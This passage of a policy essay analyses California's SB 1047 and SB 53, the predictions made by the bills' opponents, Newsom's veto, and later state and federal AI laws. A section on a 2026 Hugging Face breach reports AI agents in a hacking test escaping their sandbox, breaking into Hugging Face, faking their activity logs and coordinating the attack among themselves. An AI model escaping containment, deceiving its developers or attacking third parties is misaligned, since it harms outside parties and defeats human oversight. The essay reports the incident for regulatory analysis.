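### Two rules that both promise survival

The size of $L_E$ doesn't help anyone choose between two rules if supporters of each say their rule prevents extinction. It can even support having no rule. Jones mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell which suggests that faster growth may be safer, because it shortens the period in which people can build dangerous technologies but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. An accelerationist can therefore appeal to the horror of extinction as sincerely as Tegmark does.

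Suppose Kokotajlo's reporting rule cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and adds no risk of tyranny, while his UN project cuts extinction risk by five points and adds $q$ points of tyranny risk. If we set ordinary costs aside and again treat tyranny as half as bad as extinction, the project is better than no rule if $q$ is below ten, but better than the reporting rule only if $q$ is below eight. If $q$ is nine, the project's supporters can truthfully say that the reduction in extinction risk outweighs its costs, but a legislature should still choose the reporting rule.

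## What SB 1047 required and what its opponents predicted

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to plan for catastrophes, test their models and keep dangerous ones off the market, but they wouldn't have needed permission to release a model. Opponents predicted that the bill would send programmers to prison, end open-source AI and drive startups out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so nobody can say what it would have done in practice, but its text shows which predictions had a basis.

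### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed duties on the developers of "covered models". The final text defined these as models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over \$100 million at average cloud prices. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the compute threshold but not the \$100 million threshold, which would rise only with inflation.

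Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if they used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and spent over \$10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of about \$70 million for $10^{26}$ operations, three companies would have fared as follows:

- A startup that spends \$50,000 on fine-tuning has no duties as a developer.
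- A company that spends \$14 million on $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations makes a "covered model derivative". It has no such duties either, but the original developer must take reasonable care that derivatives like this one don't cause a catastrophe.
- A company that spends \$35 million on $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations has all the duties of a developer.

The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than \$10 million, so on a literal reading the startup's copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This gap may have been a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove a model's safeguards. The state could still have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" any harm that followed.

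The catastrophes in question were "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least \$500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from an AI system that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence;
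- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model, including for what others might do by modifying it, and when the developer would shut it down. The developer had to publish the protocol without trade secrets or anything dangerous to reveal, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

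Before release, the developer had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or complying with the law. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled.

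From 2026 the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, again with sensitive parts removed. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Employees could report violations or dangerous models to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the developer could not stop or punish them. The same protection applied to contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and to reports about dangerous models too small to be covered models.

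Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, ask what it was for, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off. The rule started at clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second, which at top speed would reach the bill's threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

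or about 12 days.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. Civil penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost \$100 million, the limits would be \$10 million and \$30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

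### What the August amendments removed

Earlier drafts were stricter. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, signed a letter with other organizations opposing the draft of 30 April because it made developers determine that a model was safe before they started training it (SIIA, 2024). The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The final bill did not require a safety determination before training or a guarantee against misuse.

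The largest changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z (2024), had sent Wiener a long legal critique on 2 August. It quotes the bill as it stood before these amendments, so readers can compare the two versions.

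| Subject | Draft in early August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly statement about risks | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, whose rules need the approval of a nine-member board |
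| Penalties | More widely available before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Could expressly include shutting down or deleting a model | A general power to seek injunctions |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered by compute alone | Covered by compute and a cost above \$10 million |

Anthropic had also asked Wiener to drop the checks on cloud customers, but the checks stayed in the bill. Several House Democrats from California had urged a veto. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

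### The predictions against the text

In a letter signed by roughly 140 AI startups, the startup investor Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from Andrew Ng's school DeepLearning.AI, made a similar complaint about perjury.

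Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google claimed in a letter that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

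Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the bill "troubling" in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* and thought it might protect big technology companies while harming small companies and the public sector. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, expected developers to stop releasing open models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in August. OpenAI (2024) cited Lofgren and Pelosi when it announced its opposition to the bill on 21 August.

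| Prediction | Who made it | What it rested on | Did the final text support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator, DeepLearning.AI | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | No. The clause was gone, and it had applied only to deliberate lies |
| The end of open models | Lofgren, Y Combinator; Meta feared fewer releases | Shutdown duty and responsibility for derivatives | The shutdown duty didn't threaten open models. Responsibility for derivatives could have discouraged releasing the very largest |
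| Liability for other people's misuse | Meta, Y Combinator, Lofgren | Harm that a model "materially enabled" | Partly. The developer first had to break one of the bill's duties |
| Companies and startups leaving California | Y Combinator, a16z, Lofgren, OpenAI | Duties on developers, with no clause about location | Little. Few startups had duties, and moving might not have ended them |
| Harm to academic research | Li and other academics | Fewer open models to study | Only indirectly. University models were far too small to be covered |
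| Benefit to large incumbents | Li, a16z | Cost of lawyers, audits and testing | Mostly not, because these costs fell on the largest developers |
| Innovation lost to unclear duties | Pelosi, Meta, DeepLearning.AI | "Reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" and missing test standards | The standards were vague. How much innovation this would have cost is a guess |

#### Prison

Y Combinator's claim about jail was wrong even about the draft it criticized. Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model isn't perjury. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* made a narrower claim, that a developer who misrepresented a model's abilities to the regulator could go to jail. That was true of the draft if the misrepresentation was deliberate.

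a16z's August letter had a better argument. Officers would have to swear to guesses about how large a disaster might be and how likely their own protocol was to fail. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, and the statements would become useless. Removing the perjury clause made this less likely but didn't remove the incentive, since officers still had to assess the same risks in writing and the attorney general could still sue.

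#### Open models and other people's misuse

Lofgren objected that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer could "pull the plug at any time". Companies that sell access to a closed model can already do this. a16z read the early August draft as requiring developers to be able to shut down every covered model, including copies of open models outside their control. Wiener said that he had never intended this, and the final wording did not require it.

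The duties about derivatives were a more serious problem. Suppose a model has learned enough biology to help someone build a weapon, but safety training makes it refuse. A closed developer can argue that the refusals and its monitoring of customers reduce the risk to a reasonable level. An open developer has to assume that somebody will train the refusals away, and the bill required tests that took such modifications into account. The bill could therefore have let one developer sell access to a model while barring another from publishing an equally capable one.

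Whether this was a defect depends on how dangerous the model is. Safety advocates would say that such a model shouldn't be open. But the developer would have to decide years before any court explained what counted as an unreasonable risk, and might keep a harmless model closed to be safe. It also couldn't use a licence to make downloaders responsible, because the bill voided contracts that shifted liability to users. According to the political newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Sherman argued that developers would be liable for situations they weren't equipped to prevent, and that this would discourage open release.

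Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that startups that would never train a covered model still cared about this because many of them can't afford to train their own models and build on open ones instead. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face supported the bill's goals in a joint letter but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-source community. After the amendments, the AI Alliance, an industry and university group, still expected the bill to increase reliance on proprietary systems.

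These fears applied to future models. Neither Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have reached the original threshold. The bill could have discouraged a company like Meta from publishing a much larger model, but it would not have affected most open models.

#### How vague was "reasonable care"?

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability". That is mostly wrong about the final text, which required "reasonable care", the standard for negligence, not strict liability. The bill directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its practices compared with those of similar developers.

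One clause gave the Chamber some support. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it didn't mention whether the developer had taken care. If a developer had tested a model thoroughly, found nothing and released it, and the model had turned out to be dangerous, the state could have argued that the developer broke this clause. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, but the clause didn't specify that standard.

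Wiener argued that the bill created little new liability, because victims can already sue a developer under ordinary negligence law. a16z answered that courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses when a contract governs the relationship. This is a reasonable point about a business that loses money because of its chatbot, but it matters much less for people injured by a weapon, who have no contract with the developer.

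Wiener also understated the state's powers. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Even the final bill let the attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred, a power that Anthropic called "a vector for overreach".

Meta's complaint about missing standards also had a basis in the final text. The bill required developers to hire auditors from January 2026 but gave the agency until January 2027 to write the rules for audits. For up to a year, auditors might have had to certify compliance with "reasonable care" without official rules for checking it. Lofgren's related claim, that companies would have to follow federal guidance that didn't exist yet, is overstated, since the bill only required them to "consider" such guidance.

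The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, also doubted that anyone could determine the "average market price" of computing. This mattered only for models that cost close to the \$100 million threshold to train. A run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations costs \$84 million at Heim and Koessler's price, but just over \$100 million if the price is 20% higher. The developer could make its own reasonable assessment of the price, so the state would have had to show that the assessment was unreasonable.

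#### Startups and relocation

Wiener said repeatedly that startups weren't covered. This was true of nearly all of them, but coverage depended on how much a model cost to train, so a new company with billions from investors could have been covered. a16z claimed that even early-stage startups routinely spent over \$100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, which doesn't show that they spent it on computing for a single model.

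a16z also warned that three existing models already exceeded $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the fine-tuning threshold. But their developers had used that much computing to train them from scratch. The threshold counted only the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, so the three models told Wiener nothing about how many startups the rule would reach.

Y Combinator said companies outside California would escape the bill. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. The final text doesn't say what connection to California a developer must have. a16z argued that because of this omission, courts would limit the bill to conduct inside the state, so developers could avoid it by leaving. A court might have agreed about a model trained and used entirely in Texas, but it would have been harder to persuade that California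 couldn't regulate a model sold to Californians.

A company could have avoided that problem by not selling in California, as Lofgren predicted some would. She and a16z both cited Meta's refusal to release some models in the EU as a precedent, and it does show that companies sometimes withhold products over regulation. But a company that withheld a model from California would have given up customers in an economy as big as a large country's, to avoid tests that the leading developers had already promised the White House they would do.

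#### Academic research

Li's worry about universities is the hardest to check, because no clause of the bill was aimed at them. A researcher who studied or cheaply modified an open model had no duties as a developer. The harm would have come later, if companies stopped publishing models that universities can't afford to train. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature later funded it. Lofgren supported the cluster and the bill's whistleblower protections.

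### Who took which side

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, but they disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it, while LeCun joined Ng and Li in criticizing it, as Fortune (2024) reported in July.

Elon Musk wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass the bill, though he called it a tough decision. The bill would likely have covered his company xAI. Buterin also supported it, although he shares the skeptics' fear of concentrated power.

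Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. It liked the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing else stopped them from making misleading statements, and it thought it could manage the cost of complying. It was still concerned about the injunctions, the audit rules, the checks on cloud customers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people might abuse. It partly blamed the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had underrated the importance of avoiding needless burdens until very late.

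OpenAI argued in its letter that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because weapons and competition with China are national matters. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by Wiener's office, pointed out that the letter didn't criticize a single provision. Wiener also had endorsements from a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre and from a former assistant secretary of defence. OpenAI's argument still had some merit, since federal agencies know much more about biological weapons than California's do. But Congress had passed no such law, and Anthropic doubted that it would act in time.

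### What the opposition says about capture

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which Li and a16z said might protect large companies. It is hard to believe that all three lobbied against a law they expected to shut out their competitors. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* offers a simpler explanation, that the bill's costs fell on them. The article adds that a16z and Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of startups, owned stakes in OpenAI.

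This is good evidence that the largest companies weren't behind the bill but, as Google's experience with the GDPR suggests, it doesn't show who would have gained from it. SB 1047 was less likely than the GDPR to favour large companies, because it didn't cover small developers.

The companies most at risk were those just reaching the frontier. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would compare its protocol with those of developers of similar models. A startup training its first \$100 million model would then have to match the protocols of Google or Anthropic, which have far more safety staff. If the leading companies adopted expensive practices, they could raise the legal standard for all the others. This could lead to regulatory capture despite the \$100 million exemption, though safety advocates might welcome the higher standard.

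Anthropic's part in the amendments is also awkward for the bill's supporters, because a company subject to the bill helped remove a proposed regulator and narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. That resembles the weakening of rules that Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. But a16z had attacked the same regulator, and the changes helped Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic, so if this was regulatory capture, it wasn't the kind that creates a cartel.

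### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September.

His message accepted much of the case for a law. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed that the state had no role. He wanted mandatory safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He didn't mention prison, open models or startups leaving, though he worried about curtailing innovation.

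His main objection was that size is a poor measure of risk. A law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He was right that the bill would not have covered those models. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but the \$100 million minimum would still have excluded a cheap model designed to work with viruses.

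But this is an argument for a broader law, and most opponents wanted a narrower one or none. If the state had answered Newsom's objection by judging every model on its dangers, it would have put the testing burden back on startups and made a16z's objection much stronger. The legislature could instead have kept the threshold for general-purpose models and added a separate rule for models trained on biological data, as President Biden's executive order had done.

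Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. That would be a serious flaw in a law about biased hiring or faulty medical advice, where the danger depends on the setting, but the objection is weaker for a law about weapons and cyberattacks, because someone can ask a chatbot sold for writing emails to help with an attack. The developer would also have tested the model as a whole, not each function separately.

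Finally, Newsom wanted any law to rest on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Lofgren had also complained that there was little evidence of catastrophic harm from advanced models. That was a fair description of the evidence in 2024, but a legislature that waits for proof of catastrophic harm may not act until the harm has happened, which Newsom said he wanted to avoid. He asked a group of experts to do the analysis. Senator Wiener's office later noted, when it announced a new bill, that Fei-Fei Li was one of the group's leaders.

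## What happened after the veto

SB 1047 never took effect, so the closest test of its opponents' predictions is Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It is a poor test because Wiener left out most of what the opponents had objected to. If California's startups and open models did badly even under SB 53, that would be strong evidence for the skeptics, but SB 1047 might still have hurt them even if they do well under SB 53.

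### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a disclosure law. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above \$500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages models it uses only internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over \$1 billion of damage, because a model helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

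Under the law, the company writes its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow it. The law itself doesn't set a safety standard.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to take reasonable care against critical harm | The company decides what to promise, and must then do it |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | No power to stop a release |
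| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but companies must describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down copies it controlled | No such duty |
| Copies that others modify | Original developer had duties | No specific duty |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk |
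| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | \$1 million per violation |

A frontier developer with less revenue only has to publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law provides little means of enforcing these duties, since its clause on civil penalties mentions only the large developers. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model has no duties unless it uses more than $10^{26}$ operations itself.

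Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter than the final law. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version with yearly outside audits from 2030. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from \$10 million to \$1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and let companies withhold their assessments of internal models from the public. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, though a skeptic of AI regulation would say the lobbyists removed the harmful parts.

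Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen other contributors, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stronger rules. It also recommends that California get better at assessing models and make sure that officials hear about serious incidents.

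### Why Ball supported the second bill

Ball talked to Wiblin about the two bills a few days before Newsom signed SB 53. "Regulation invites path dependency," Ball said, meaning that early rules shape what follows. He thought governments could do small things about AI but didn't yet understand it well enough for ambitious ones. SB 53 is small in this sense, because a legislature can repeal a reporting duty without forcing the industry to restructure.

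Ball had originally entered the field to defend open models. He told Wiblin that he had usually defended them by citing innovation, because people would listen to that, but that his deeper reason was to stop AI companies from becoming too powerful. SB 1047 could have discouraged a company from publishing a very large model, while SB 53 gives it little reason not to publish one.

The new reasoning models had also impressed Ball, who thinks government is well placed to deal with catastrophes that markets and insurers handle badly. He advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies SB 53 covers.

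### Later state laws

New York passed Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act in 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In 2026 Illinois passed Representative Daniel Didech's SB 315. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. The law may show whether opponents of SB 1047 were right that auditors would have no agreed standards to apply.

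Two California measures of September 2026 concern AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have let auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. That is close to Ball's proposal for competing certifiers.

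Wiener, Bores and Didech don't think their own laws are enough. In September 2026 they asked the leading companies to negotiate a slower pace of development, with independent verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### What can be measured since January 2026

After eleven months of SB 53, there is very little public evidence about its effects.

| Effect | What was known by the end of November 2026 |
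|---|---|
| Company formation | No official figure for AI. The Census Bureau counts applications to start businesses by broad sector |
| Venture funding | Private firms publish totals, but no study separates the law's effect from the investment boom |
| Relocations | No official count of AI companies that left California, or of their reasons |
| Open-weight releases | No before-and-after study. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, though SB 53 let it publish the weights |
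| Compliance costs | Companies don't have to report them. Alexander's 2025 estimate for such laws was about 1% of training costs |
| Incident reports | Confidential. The first state summary is due from January 2027 |
| Alleged violations | At least one public accusation, against OpenAI |
| Enforcement | The attorney general has announced an investigation of OpenAI |

Better funding figures wouldn't settle much either. Suppose investors put \$100 billion into Californian AI companies the year before the law and \$200 billion the year after, but would have put in \$204 billion without it. The law would have cost the state \$4 billion of investment, while the figures would show only that funding had doubled. Anthropic's stock-market listing shows that investors will still back a company SB 53 covers, but it doesn't show whether a smaller company would have raised more without the law.

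Economists would normally compare California with a state that had no such law. That is difficult here because the law's full duties apply to only a handful of companies, which don't have to be based in California. A developer in Texas may have to comply too, so a company has less reason to move.

Taxes make departures even harder to interpret. A proposed one-time tax on billionaires would cover those living in California on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. If a founder left for Florida that winter, the tax is a much more likely reason than SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework.

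SB 53's duties are also light, and the main developers had already taken on many of them. The legislature noted in the act that they were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. SB 53 may therefore have changed little for the companies it covers, so low costs of complying with it would not show that SB 1047 would have been cheap to comply with.

#### Incidents and alleged violations

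The public can't find out how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions officials share with the governor and legislators may be redacted. The yearly summary will contain only anonymous totals. A first total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that companies aren't complying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying.

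In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model with such strong cyber skills, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. Under SB 53, the dispute is about what OpenAI's own framework means, and OpenAI can change that framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

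### The Hugging Face breach

The absence of a stronger law may also have caused harm, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best case for examining this. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what followed. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment whose only route out was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Then they broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions.

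Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI first said the models had been looking for the test's answers. The evaluation group METR later thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

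#### What SB 53 required

SB 53 makes developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

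An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The official was clearly right about the first three kinds, since nobody was hurt and the damage seems to have been far below \$1 billion.

The fourth is more arguable. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer for the state could have argued that OpenAI had to report the incident, but would have had difficulty proving a material increase in the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or \$1 billion in damage.

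OpenAI still had to explain in its framework how it managed the risk that models used internally would get around oversight, and it had to follow that framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the breach. If he finds that OpenAI didn't follow its framework, he can seek up to \$1 million for each violation.

#### Would SB 1047 have applied?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) mostly supports him on reporting. The bill's safety incidents included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, with no exception for tests. The incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, such as \$500 million of damage. OpenAI could have disputed this, but its case would have been much weaker than under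 SB 53.

A 72-hour deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI announced its part in the breach within days of tracing it. The deadline might have mattered more in May, when, according to Mission Local, OpenAI noticed irregular activity. Mission Local also reported that Reuters had linked the company to another incident that month, in which agents hijacked a German website. The public didn't learn of the hijacking until September.

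The case that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident is weaker. Its ban on using dangerous models didn't apply to "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could still have run a hacking test without its usual filters. A court would have had to decide whether this test was reasonable, given the flaw in the sandbox's only exit. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care, even before training, to keep a model from posing unreasonable risks. An auditor might have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests, but nobody knew about the flaw, and the state might not yet have issued its audit rules.

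SB 1047 would have allowed a larger penalty. If OpenAI had violated the bill and the violation had harmed property, the company could have been fined up to \$50 million for a model that cost \$500 million in training compute. That might have made it more careful with its sandbox, although the damage to its reputation was probably a stronger incentive than either fine.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks SB 1047 would have let California begin mandatory audits and oblige companies to do more to prevent such incidents. Instead, the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. A legal duty to admit auditors would have made it harder for OpenAI to set those limits.

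Skeptics can reply that existing law already covers hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally requires intent, which is hard to show when no person decided to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, but other companies would learn from the lawsuit only after the damage was done.

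In 2024, eight California members of Congress called the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they don't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still prefers federal regulation and wants a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blames for the breach.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once fought (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face breach, but it might miss an agent that hijacks a website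 without reading anything confidential. Monitoring for such conduct also doesn't mean reporting it to the state, so the legislature would still have to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Many opponents of state AI laws now say the real burden is complying with fifty different sets of rules. They want Congress to pre-empt those laws by passing a federal law that overrides them.

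- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill also fails, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.
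- **20 March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a national standard. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalize developers for what third parties do with their models, says the plan quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).
- **14 May 2026:** Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law based on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department sue but before any court rules.
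- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft that would stop states from regulating how developers build AI for three years.
- **1 July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a policy statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
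- **19 November 2026:** Trahan proposes to let stricter state laws survive.

By the end of November 2026, Congress had not overridden any state's AI safety law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that only Congress can do so. The executive order has also been slow to take effect. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but other steps had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. That month the administration was reportedly considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Federal control could therefore turn out much stricter for AI companies than the state disclosure laws it would replace.

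The June draft was stricter than SB 53 in several ways. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have had to give independent auditors full access to records, staff and systems every six months, and could have been fined up to \$1 million per violation per day. In exchange, they would have been exempt from new state rules on development for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants a disclosure law there, called three years "a lifetime in AI" in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

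#### How much do differing rules cost?

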